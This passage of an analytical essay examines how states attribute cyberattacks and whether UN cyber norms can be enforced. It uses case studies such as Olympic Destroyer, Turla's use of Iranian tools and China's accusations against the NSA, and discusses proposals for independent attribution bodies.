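Delay is a bigger obstacle to self-defence, which has to meet an immediate need. Finlay and Payne give the example of WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 230,000 computers within a day in May 2017. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December. Even if WannaCry had been serious enough to count as an armed attack, the right to respond with force might have lapsed by then.

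A government can avoid most of these risks by responding in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, which can include economic sanctions. Germany notes that EU cyber sanctions against particular people or organisations do not in themselves attribute an attack to a state. A government can therefore punish a hacker without proving that any state is legally responsible. Banks doubts that such mild responses deter much.

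Finlay and Payne think the legal test of attribution for the gravest attacks is so hard to meet that victims may retaliate in secret instead. They would keep a strict test for any response that uses force and lower it for all others. A victim could then take countermeasures against the country an attack appeared to come from, even without evidence that its government was involved. They argue that a mistake would do less damage when the response doesn't involve force, and that the threat of liability would encourage governments to cooperate. But attackers could then choose which country gets blamed by routing an attack through it.

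### How sure a victim has to be

The International Law Commission deliberately left questions of evidence out of its articles. Lawyers usually describe four standards of proof, from weakest to strongest:

- Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it.
- A preponderance of evidence is more persuasive than the evidence against it.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable.
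- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt.

International courts do not apply a single standard of proof to every case. For countermeasures, CCDCOE finds that they tend to ask for clear and convincing evidence, and that the injured state bears the burden of proof. Some writers would prefer to make the state that owns the servers prove its innocence, because it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues do not think existing law supports this.

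The prevailing view among scholars is that a harsher response should require better proof. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly calls for more confidence when the breach is graver. It also suggests that a state under devastating attack might need less evidence than one suffering disruption, because it has to respond at once. These two ideas conflict in the case of the hospital. The attack is grave, so the victim should be very sure who is responsible, but it may not have time to find out if patients are in danger.

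Governments have mostly chosen flexible wording for the standard of proof in attribution. In 2016 the United States said that each state is its own judge of the facts and need only act reasonably, because absolute certainty is impossible. Germany and Italy ask for a "sufficient level of confidence". The Netherlands thinks the burden of proof should vary with the seriousness of the breach and of the planned countermeasure. Brazil warns that the technical difficulty of tracing attacks does not justify lowering the standard. Russia wants the UN experts' line about substantiating accusations to become a binding rule, and it objects to public blame without technical evidence. Many governments, including those of Canada, France, Israel and New Zealand, hold that they have no legal duty to publish their evidence.

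It is hard to disagree with most of these formulas, and as hard to apply them as the UN's "substantiated".

The Chinese and European lawyers on Chen's team could not agree on a standard of proof either. The Europeans hold that international law sets none outside court. In their view, a state that acts on thin evidence takes a risk, but its response is not unlawful for that reason if it has identified the right culprit. The Chinese lawyers think there must be some threshold, even if nobody can yet say where it is.

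They also disagree about evidence that a victim has obtained illegally. Suppose the victim broke into a government network and found the order to attack the hospital. The Europeans would let the victim rely on the order but hold it responsible for the break-in. The Chinese lawyers would not let the victim rely on the order, and they would regard any countermeasure based on it as unlawful. Their rule would protect states from intrusive investigations, but it would also deny victims one of the few ways to catch a guilty state.

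### Breaking the law without getting caught

Both arguments show that a victim needs attribution to punish someone, but not that a norm has no effect without attribution.

The legal argument confuses whether an act is attributable to a state with whether anyone has managed to attribute it. Only the first is required for the act to be wrongful. If a minister orders the contractor to attack the hospital and he does so, the state has broken the law and owes reparation, even if the order never leaks. Several governments' published positions draw a similar distinction. Finland says that the technical difficulty of identifying an attacker has no consequence for the legal rules, and Norway calls the link between a state and its hackers a question of evidence, not of unclear law. Pakistan has a point about enforcing the law, but the law still applies to an undiscovered attacker.

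The legal argument also does not reach the UN norms where they go further than the law, because they are voluntary.

Some governments ask their lawyers before they approve an operation. If those lawyers ever talk a minister out of attacking a hospital, a norm has bound a state without any attribution. Someone who thinks norms cannot bind without attribution could reply that a duty nobody can enforce is not a real duty. This is probably true of a government that obeys rules only out of fear, and after two decades of intrusions CSIS understandably wants consequences for attackers.

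## The case that attribution already works well enough

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014), then in the war studies department of King's College London, argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators start out uncertain and reduce their uncertainty as far as skill, time and money allow. This view rejects the idea that states either can attribute attacks or cannot, which Pakistan assumed when it said that states had yet to solve the problem of attribution. Rid and Buchanan say governments and companies had been attributing attacks successfully for years, while much of the academic debate still treated attribution as an intractable technical problem.

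If they are right, norms may well depend on attribution and still be in reasonable shape.

### More effort, less doubt

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in. Other analysts combine this with non-technical information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have run it. At the top level, officials decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to increase with each level, because a log file can show how someone entered a network but rarely why.

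The quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have and the attacker's skill. A government can provide more resources and sometimes more time. It can't make the attacker less skilled, but Rid and Buchanan are not very worried about this because even good hackers make mistakes. A single slip can give an attacker away, which reverses the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used to ask for technical help, and that led investigators to an email address containing his real name.

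Rid and Buchanan leave it to governments to decide when attribution is good enough to act on, so their view is hard to refute. Any government that acts has already decided it knew enough.

### Why the gravest attacks may be the easiest to trace

Victims also choose how hard to investigate, and a company or agency may barely look into an intrusion that did no obvious damage. The political scientist Jon Lindsay based an argument about deterrence on this sort of choice in *Tipping the Scales* (2015). He expects victims to find the most serious attacks easiest to attribute, even if they never solve most of the minor ones.

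Part of the reason is motivation. A government that had lost its power grid would assign its best analysts to the case, and might use secret sources that it would never risk over stolen files. It might also be willing to retaliate without complete certainty.

A serious attack also takes more preparation, so the attackers leave more evidence behind. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious software (malware) that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at the Natanz plant and would have needed the same model of centrifuge to test it on. Rid and Buchanan point out that few governments, and probably no private groups, could have managed this. Investigators therefore had a short list of suspects before they traced any servers.

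An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect an attacker's decision. Suppose a spy agency values a set of export files at 10 units, and expects a 5 per cent chance that the victim will identify it and impose a punishment that does it 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit, so the agency steals the files. Crippling a power grid might be worth 100 units to the agency, but if the chance of identification is 80 per cent and the punishment would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 400 units and the agency leaves the grid alone.

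Lindsay reaches a similar result with a formal model in which the costs of breaking in and of retaliating change with the value of the target. It predicts many small anonymous attacks and few grave ones, with deterrence failing almost everywhere except where victims need it most. On this view, if Canada failed to solve the theft of its export files, that would not prove much about attacks on hospitals.

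The prediction is hard to test. States have carried out few devastating cyberattacks, as Lindsay would expect, but they may find such attacks difficult or see little to gain from them. A state that does plan one has more reason to spend money disguising it, and its victim will be in more of a hurry. Sakellariadis objects in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that deterrence requires victims to know more than who attacked them, and that finding out the rest takes even longer.

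### How investigators work

An investigation usually begins when a scan picks up an indicator of compromise.

Servers are often the most productive lead. Attackers need them to send commands and collect stolen data, and because setting up new ones takes money and effort, groups tend to use the same servers in several operations. An investigator who finds one address in two intrusions has reason to connect them. The evidence a server provides depends on how the attacker got it. If the attacker rented it, the rental company may have registration and login records. A server that the attacker owns may reveal a location. A hijacked computer like Karen's in Arkansas leads first to an innocent owner.

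Analysts also look for code shared between pieces of malware, since programmers usually reuse some code. Stuxnet shared important modules with Duqu, a spying program, and because that code was not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. The method fails when the shared code is public. So many hackers use Mimikatz, a free tool for stealing passwords, that finding it is almost no help in identifying them. Even rare code may identify only a supplier. The security company FireEye, for example, found that several groups were getting the same software from a common source.

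Hackers' working hours can help investigators identify them. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors said the officers' malware connected for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and that they turned it off at lunchtime and on weekends. Language can help too. In a spying program called Careto, the Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish settings and slang that it thought few foreigners would use. Rid and Buchanan accept that attackers can easily fake both kinds of evidence.

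The choice of targets is harder to fake. Thieves want credit card numbers and intelligence agencies want secrets, so an intruder who steals unwanted data as a disguise wastes time and risks discovery. Some malware even contains search terms that show what its operators want. One operation revealed in 2014 searched infected computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

Investigators can occasionally trace hacking to a named person. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the American security company CrowdStrike, was tracking a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records linked the name to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, which had a folder called "office". He used details in the pictures to identify a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

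This is unusually good evidence, and it matters legally because a state is responsible for what its officers do in that role, even when nobody can produce an order. Rid and Buchanan find it convincing. They also report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical about research into hackers' online identities.

None of these clues proves much by itself, so analysts combine them and test rival explanations. But five clues pointing to the same country are much weaker evidence if one person could have planted them all. For example, an attacker who writes comments in Russian to mislead analysts will probably also change the computer's clock to match.

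### What only governments can see

Malware seldom reveals who ordered an attack. To find that out, investigators may need to intercept the attackers' phone calls or emails, or recruit someone who knows them. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigation can use its "aperture", and they think only states can have a wide enough one to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

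Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA, American universities and other targets that came to light in 1998. The intruders stole information ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data, and the FBI was overwhelmed at first. In early 1999 the Defense Department joined the investigation and added intercepted communications and human sources. Analysts also checked old aerial and satellite images of suspicious buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they could not have done from the digital traces alone.

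| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How an attacker could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and domain names | Victims, hosting companies, security companies | Rent under a false name, or hijack someone else's |
| Malware code | Anyone with a copy | Imitate another group's code |
| Working hours and language | Anyone with the malware or the victim's logs | Change the clock or write in another language |
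| Choice of targets | Victims, and companies with many customers | Attack irrelevant targets as well |
| Intercepted communications | Governments | Stage a conversation for the eavesdroppers |
| Human sources | Governments | Feed the source a false story |

The public therefore sees mostly the evidence that is easier to fake. Security companies published nearly all the material that Rid and Buchanan use, while governments kept most of their own evidence secret. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the American company Cisco, says that organisations with intercepts or human sources may be the least likely to share what they know, because doing so could expose how they learned it.

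### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, the same year as Moonlight Maze, someone broke into unclassified US military computers through a known flaw in their operating system, and American officials wrongly suspected a state. The United States was preparing to bomb Iraq in a dispute over weapons inspections, and some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, so officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

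The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been coaching them.

The attack's timing, target and route made Iraq look responsible, though nobody had tried to frame it. Asking CSIS's questions for victims, such as whose strategic interests an attack served, would have strengthened that mistaken suspicion. Investigators identified the attackers within weeks, as Rid and Buchanan would expect, but this was useful only because the United States had not already retaliated. The attackers were also teenagers, who are easier to catch than an intelligence service.

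### TV5Monde

In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and it did not resume full operations for 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. On the station's Facebook page, the hackers threatened French soldiers fighting the Islamic State and posted what they said were identity cards and CVs of the soldiers' relatives. The authorities thought the attack was probably a "terrorist act", which was a reasonable first guess three months after gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

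The hackers' disguise, a new name and different politics, lasted about two months. By 9 June the police were concentrating on APT28, a group of Russian hackers, according to *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015). Hackread's *From TV5Monde to Govt* reports that investigators had found network addresses and techniques that matched APT28's.

France took much longer to say so officially. In 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* identified several well-known hacking groups, including CyberCaliphate, as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. France formally blamed the GRU only on 29 April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), which added that such attacks were contrary to the UN norms. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, released a technical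 report the same day, *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the APT28 Intrusion Set* (2025), but it covers the group's activities since 2021.

The investigators saw through the disguise in two months, a good result for technical attribution. But the government took ten years to invoke the norms against the suspect, which is a poor result for anyone hoping to enforce them. Forensic work can hardly explain most of that delay.

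### Olympic Destroyer

The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, worked much harder at misleading investigators. On 9 February, around the start of the opening ceremony, their malware wiped files and disabled thousands of computers. It knocked out Wi-Fi and display screens and prevented visitors from printing their tickets. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that it stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort.

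Researchers soon found clues pointing to three different countries. Cisco Talos noticed similarities to NotPetya, the destructive malware that Britain blamed on Russia the same month. Intezer, an Israeli company, found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Chinese tool was itself derived from Mimikatz. Intezer also found an encryption function that it had previously seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Microsoft's security team thought it had found an exploit that NotPetya had also used, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

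Other clues led to Lazarus, a North Korean group. But five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name a culprit and warned that such a mixture of code might be a false flag.

The best evidence against Lazarus was a piece of metadata called the Rich header. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, the linker, which assembles the finished file, adds a hidden block of data near the beginning. The block lists the tools used, their versions and how many components each produced, so unrelated programs seldom have the same one. Kaspersky found that the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to that of a known Lazarus wiper and matched no other file, clean or malicious, that the company had seen.

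Kaspersky then checked the header's list of components against the program itself. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The researchers reconstructed the wiper's source code and built it with Visual Studio 2010. The new header was completely different, with 58 C components and 14 C++ components, compared with 11 and 3 in the suspicious header.

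The only reasonable explanation was that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus file into the wiper. Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper, which someone had uploaded from France on the day of the attack. The attackers seem to have built it in a hurry after the attack had started, to remove an hour's delay before the computers shut down. Its Rich header was genuine, apparently because the attackers had forgotten to fake it.

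Other details had never fitted the attribution to North Korea. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". Kim Jong-un's sister was a guest at the opening ceremony, so it would have been an odd time for North Korea to attack. Kaspersky had found the matching header on 13 February, thought it too good to be true, and published its explanation in early March.

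Clearing North Korea did not identify the culprit. Kaspersky traced a control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria, and from there to a buyer who had connected through a commercial privacy service in Norway. Another lead ended at a small network in Kazakhstan. The attackers had used some services that APT28 favoured, but Kaspersky couldn't tell whether APT28 was responsible or someone was framing it too. Kaspersky is Russian and might have its own reasons for caution, but Cisco Talos, an American company, also found the evidence too contradictory to name anyone. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018).

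American intelligence agencies seem to have been less puzzled about who was responsible. Within weeks of the attack, two unnamed US officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military spies were behind it. Kaspersky reasonably complained that nobody could verify this.

The formal accusations came in October 2020. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm, and said that the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's cyber agency had high confidence that the attribution was "almost certainly (95%+)" right. Kaspersky's tentative hint about APT28 had therefore pointed to the right agency but the wrong group.

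On the same day, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of the unit in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). According to the indictment, which the department also published, the officers studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so that they could imitate it, and logged into a server in Moscow shortly after launching the attack to look for news about it. An indictment is only an accusation, and this one does not explain how investigators knew these things, but nobody could have learned them from the malware. Prosecutors thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments for their help, so the evidence was probably not all secret intelligence.

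The case supports Rid and Buchanan fairly well. An intelligence service made a serious attempt to frame another country, analysts exposed the forgery within a month, and two governments eventually named a specific military unit. The case also shows that attribution depends heavily on how good the forgery is. If the hackers had built their wiper with the 1998 software, the header would not have contradicted the code so obviously. They needed months of study to imitate another group, and AI might shorten that time.

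Guessing wrong in the meantime also does harm. Cisco Talos warns that a guilty state can deny an accusation by quoting researchers who publicly blamed someone else.

### Turla's Iranian cover

Kaspersky recognized the header as fake because it did not match the rest of the file. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency described a case in which the misleading evidence was genuine.

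The hackers belonged to Turla, a group that analysts widely link to Russia. They had obtained two Iranian hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, and tried them on networks they had already broken into. They then scanned computers in dozens of countries for a back door that the Iranians had left in their victims' systems. They also broke into the Iranian group's control servers and used them to send Turla's malware to the Iranians' victims. The two agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know about this.

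A victim who investigated one of these intrusions might have found genuine Iranian software and a genuine Iranian server controlling it, so checking whether the clues were authentic would not have helped. Investigators could identify Turla in some cases because an address linked to it used a program that an address linked to the Iranians had installed earlier. An investigator has to be watching both groups to notice that. A few large security companies can do so, and a national intelligence agency may be able to. The American company Symantec had reported in June 2019 that Turla had hijacked Iranian servers for an attack in the Middle East.

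Turla may not have been trying to frame Iran, since access to the Iranians' victims was valuable in itself. But its use of Iranian tools still confused experts for a time. In 2017 the British agency described Neuron and Nautilus as Turla's tools, and only later concluded that they were Iranian.

### Deceptions that nobody has found

In each of these cases, one of the first suspicions was wrong, and investigators corrected it after weeks, months or a couple of years. The errors came from officials under pressure, from companies racing to publish, or from a victim's natural assumptions. The later formal accusations against Russia have held up so far, though Russia denies them. Canada had known about the breach of its export system for only ten days by 5 December 2026, so its failure to name anyone by then is weak evidence against Rid and Buchanan.

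But this record includes only deceptions that failed. If the GRU had succeeded in framing North Korea, textbooks would now describe the attack on the Olympics as North Korean. Nobody can calculate how often false flags succeed, because the successful ones are attributed to the wrong attacker. Rid and Buchanan's examples have a similar bias, because they come mainly from companies' published reports, and a company is more likely to publish a case it has solved.

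Some victims do not know they have been attacked. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 and later found an early version that dated from November 2005. It wore out centrifuges gradually, so the damage could pass for ordinary mechanical failure. This is a difficulty for Lindsay's argument, because Stuxnet was as grave a cyberattack as any state had carried out, and Iran could not start looking for the attacker until it realised it had been attacked.

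It seems unlikely that many false flags in major attacks have gone undetected. A false flag has to fool other countries' spies as well as the companies that study the malware, and keep fooling them as sources defect and documents leak. Turla's cover was close to the best possible, and it still failed. The argument is much weaker for routine spying, which few people examine closely.

Attackers know better than anyone else which of their attacks they have got away with. An intelligence service can take that into account when it decides whether to risk another.

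## The case that accusers must prove their claims to others

Britain and the United States were probably right about who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, but a diplomat from Kenya or Peru could not be sure, because the two governments withheld much of their evidence. Some governments and lawyers therefore hold that an accusation should count for little until people outside the accusing government can test it, even if they accept that norms need attribution and that good investigators can supply it.

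### Secret evidence and a common rule

The UN norms are meant for every state, but only a few states can enforce them if enforcement means making accusations based on secret intelligence. In *Stateless Attribution*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) observe that many governments, perhaps most, lack the expertise and intelligence to investigate attacks themselves. These states can face accusations but can't make their own unless a more capable ally shares evidence with them.

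Public accusations reflect the accusers' interests as well as the attackers' conduct, because states choose whom to accuse. By 2017 the United States had not publicly blamed China for the theft of tens of millions of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, although many people thought China was responsible. Companies are selective too. According to Davis and colleagues, critics have accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and the head of FireEye had reservations about publicising US-backed attacks.

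The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) wants international law to require that any public accusation against a state include enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate it. A government could still complain in private or say nothing. She argues that states also need this evidence to develop norms, because they must know what other states do in cyberspace. In her account, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have been blocking such standards.

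Her test does not require accusers to convince the accused. The important audience is everyone who has not yet taken a side. When a Dutch-led investigation traced the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 to Russian units in eastern Ukraine, Russia denied it, but Davis and colleagues point out that the investigators' published technical details persuaded most other people.

### What China and Russia ask for

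China and Russia both complain about accusations without proof, but what they brought to the UN in July 2026 hardly touches the subject.

*China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which the Chinese delegation submitted to the Global Mechanism's first plenary, does not contain the words "attribution", "evidence" or "accusation". China comes closest to these topics when it asks countries to view cybersecurity in a "fact-based, comprehensive and objective manner", in a passage mostly about technological monopolies and treating too many things as security threats. China also wants countries to settle their differences through dialogue, and it objects to "small-circle governance" and to private companies taking over the role of states.

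China would forbid any country to sabotage another's critical infrastructure, in which it includes finance and e-government. China does not explain how anyone would establish that a country had done so.

Chinese officials demand proof when others accuse China. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced they had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, which they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and run. The alleged targets included NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, according to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026). The next day Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence", according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

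Russia has a more definite position on paper, since it wants the UN experts' advice on substantiating accusations to become binding. At the July plenary, its delegation called for legally binding agreements in general, a better directory of official contacts, and UN-run cyber exercises. NAIIS, a Russian association, recommended drawing on Russia's concept for a UN convention on information security. Its account of the session does not mention attribution, or any court or inspectors to decide whether an accuser had proved its case.

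### China as an accuser

Chinese officials used to suggest that attribution was nearly impossible, according to Davis and colleagues. They have since become fairly confident practitioners.

In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged agents of the US National Security Agency (NSA) on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games there, as Chen, Master and Lee reported for Reuters in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. The police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. A Chinese government centre counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, but that total does not help identify who was behind any of them.

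China's Ministry of State Security made the more detailed accusation on 19 October 2025. It said that the NSA had spent years breaking into the National Time Service Center, which generates the country's standard time. According to the ministry, the agency stole information from staff members' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and later tried to get into a key timing system. The ministry said it had evidence, but its WeChat post contained none, according to Fortune (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025) reported the NSA's reply that it does not confirm or deny media allegations about its operations. Lin later complained that the United States had never responded.

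Anyone who stopped at the WeChat post would have missed the interesting part. CNCERT, China's national emergency response team for computer networks, published a technical report on the same attack, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu carried. The report counts 42 tools, modules and malicious files and explains what the main ones did:

- A program that CNCERT calls eHome_0cx hid among normal Windows services, erased traces of itself from memory and loaded the other tools.
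- Back_Eleven, named after a number it sent when it first connected, built encrypted tunnels to the attackers.
- New-Dsz-Implant stole data through 25 add-on modules.

CNCERT also gave many server addresses and dates for the intrusion, which appear in Efficient Ops's English summary, *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center*.

The link to the NSA rests largely on New-Dsz-Implant, which CNCERT found to be closely related to an NSA hacking tool called DanderSpritz. An outsider with copies of both could compare them. Malpedia's *DanderSpritz*, an entry in a public malware library, provides an automatic detection rule and links to documentation from 2017. That documentation exists because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April 2017, as the Chinese security company Antiy records. Anyone could therefore have studied DanderSpritz and built something similar in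 the more than six years before the intrusions, which CNCERT dates to August 2023. Because the code was public, the similarity is weak evidence that the NSA was responsible, though the agency is an obvious suspect and may well have kept developing the tool.

In August 2026 an unnamed expert told the Global Times about two more groups. The expert said one of them, NightEagle, had stolen emails from a single victim for nearly a year and was interested in Chinese AI companies. The article attributes such activity to the United States but gives no evidence that readers can check.

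### One test for both sides

The American government supported its August 2026 accusation with an affidavit, a sworn statement that listed victims and described intrusions going back to at least 2018, according to 姜 (2026), in *又来翻炒！美声称司法部、美联储等机构遭“中国黑客”攻击，中方严词驳斥*, a Chinese report that cites Reuters. A court authorised the seizures, so the government had to satisfy at least one person outside the executive branch, but that person was an American judge, whose approval will not reassure Beijing.

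American companies have sometimes disclosed more than their government. In 2013 Mandiant, a security company, accused a Chinese military unit of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. It published more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, the locations of buildings and details of three people it linked to the hacking. China's defence ministry replied that the report lacked technical proof and that network addresses can be stolen. Jeffrey Carr, who ran another American security company, complained that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits. His criticism supports the case for disclosure, because he could hardly have made it if Mandiant had kept its evidence secret.

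| Accusation | What an outsider could check | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| China against the NSA, time centre (2025) | Tools, dates, server addresses, likeness to DanderSpritz | Whether the NSA was using the tools |
| China against the NSA, Winter Games (2025) | Whether the three named people exist | Whether they work for the NSA and took part |
| United States against QTFY (2026) | The seized domains; victims can confirm intrusions | Whether the Chinese state sponsored the group |
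| Mandiant against a Chinese military unit (2013) | Indicators, buildings, online identities | Whether the unit's soldiers did the hacking |

By this test, China and the United States are closer than either would like to admit. CNCERT's report is a respectable technical document, and readers who dismiss it because it is Chinese should be equally skeptical of an FBI statement. The Winter Games accusation offers much less evidence. On both sides, the evidence tends to stop short of linking the hackers to the government that supposedly sent them.

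### Sources that publication would burn

Secret intelligence is most useful in that gap, but accusers have good reasons not to publish it. Microsoft's June 2016 paper *From Articulation to Implementation* gives several. A government that has spotted a foreign intruder may want to keep watching. It may have used a detection method that the attacker does not know about, or fear that an exposed attacker will change its methods and become harder to find. Even ordinary technical evidence loses value once published, and Mandiant admitted that releasing its indicators would shorten their useful life.

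Eichensehr's standard partly addresses this, because an accuser has to publish only enough evidence for others to corroborate the charge. The Sony Pictures case shows how that might work. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea, gave three general technical reasons and withheld the rest to protect its sources. Many experts were unconvinced. Just over a year later, a group of companies led by the analytics firm Novetta published a detailed study linking the attack to the Lazarus group. The companies corroborated much of the FBI's case without seeing its secret evidence, but they did not say that North Korea was behind Lazarus.

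Under a strict rule that accusers must prove their claims to others, a victim could publish its malware analysis to prove which group attacked it. But to prove that a ministry ordered the attack, it might have to reveal that it had listened to the minister through a tapped phone. The rule would most benefit states that work through contractors, because a victim needs evidence of the order to accuse them.

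One way out is to show the secret evidence to somebody trustworthy instead of publishing it.

### Microsoft's two plans

In 2014 several writers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed an international council that would attribute illegal cyber campaigns by states and settle the resulting disputes. Microsoft's 2016 paper proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine the evidence in major cases, have others review their work, and publish some of their findings. Microsoft wanted members from every region, including at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and preferred decisions by consensus.

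Russia, China and the United States are all permanent members of the UN Security Council. A body that needs their agreement is unlikely to find any of them guilty of anything serious. The same need for agreement has left states in the Global Mechanism arguing over who may choose its facilitators.

Microsoft apparently saw the difficulty and published a different plan in April 2017 (dated by Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal*, 2017). *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* proposed a non-governmental body led by technology companies. The body could consult government experts, but no government could veto its reports. It would take only the most serious cases, such as attacks on power and water companies, financial clearing systems or core internet infrastructure, so the theft of Canada's export-permit files would probably not have qualified.

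### RAND's consortium

Davis and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, went further and proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude states from membership. They thought governments would bring evidence they could not share, bend findings to suit their interests and steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. The consortium would instead have 20 to 40 members from technology companies, universities and research organisations.

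Suppose Canada had taken the breach of its export system to the consortium. Only a victim could apply, and the members could choose which cases to take, much as the US Supreme Court does. A minority of members might be enough to accept one. Canada would have to give investigators access to its network records, under confidentiality agreements, and other companies or governments could volunteer evidence. Usually fewer than ten people would do the forensic work. Members would analyse the evidence separately before comparing conclusions, and others would look for flaws in the result. The parties concerned, presumably including the suspect, would have time to respond before publication. The consortium would publish its findings and evidence but would not recommend punishment.

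RAND set no fixed standard of proof. Each finding would carry a level of confidence, and if members could not agree, they would publish majority and minority opinions. This is more honest than a simple verdict, though a suspected state would certainly quote the minority opinion.

The obvious weakness of such a body is that it would have no spies and would depend on digital traces. At a conference in 2017, the security researcher Sandro Gaycken warned that an attack can be disguised so that "98 per cent of the digital traces point to someone else", The Express Tribune reported. Davis and colleagues accept that the body could not solve every case, and that in some it would only announce that government intelligence was needed.

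The Olympics attack suggests how the consortium would perform. Kaspersky and Cisco Talos, the sort of investigators it would recruit, could not name the culprit from the malware, and the consortium would probably have done no better. But a joint statement from its specialists in several countries that the evidence against North Korea was forged would have been useful. Governments could also have offered the consortium secret evidence about the GRU, but it would then have faced the problem it was supposed to solve, which is whether to rely on material that it could not publish.

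### Why nobody built it

RAND's plan needed no treaty, so no government could have blocked it at the UN, but it did need money and willing companies. Davis and colleagues suggested that charities could pay at first and the UN later, or that large technology companies could share the cost, though they worried about how it would look if rich companies paid for a court of their own. They also listed Kaspersky, CrowdStrike, Huawei and ZTE as possible members, which was optimistic in 2017 and looks more so now that EU states have kept a Russian security company out of the UN plenary. Microsoft had already noted that a company may hesitate to accuse a government that is its customer. AI companies could have the same problem.

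Mueller and colleagues were still presenting plans for an international attribution organisation in 2018. Microsoft and the Hewlett Foundation prepared to launch a non-profit that would call out attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft, Hewlett Foundation preparing to launch nonprofit that calls out cyberattacks*. There was demand for this, the former American homeland security official Paul Rosenzweig told CyberScoop, because a government's accusations get mixed up with trade, war and the rest of its relations with the accused. But in 2023 the Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* was still calling for new mechanisms to strengthen attribution, and the UN has not created an attribution organisation.

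### Accusations with many signatures

Governments have meanwhile found that accusing together is an easier way to look less partial. In August 2025, agencies from more than a dozen countries blamed three Chinese technology companies for helping cyber-espionage campaigns, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. Western commentators suspected that China's accusation against the United States two months later was partly meant to distract from the joint accusation.

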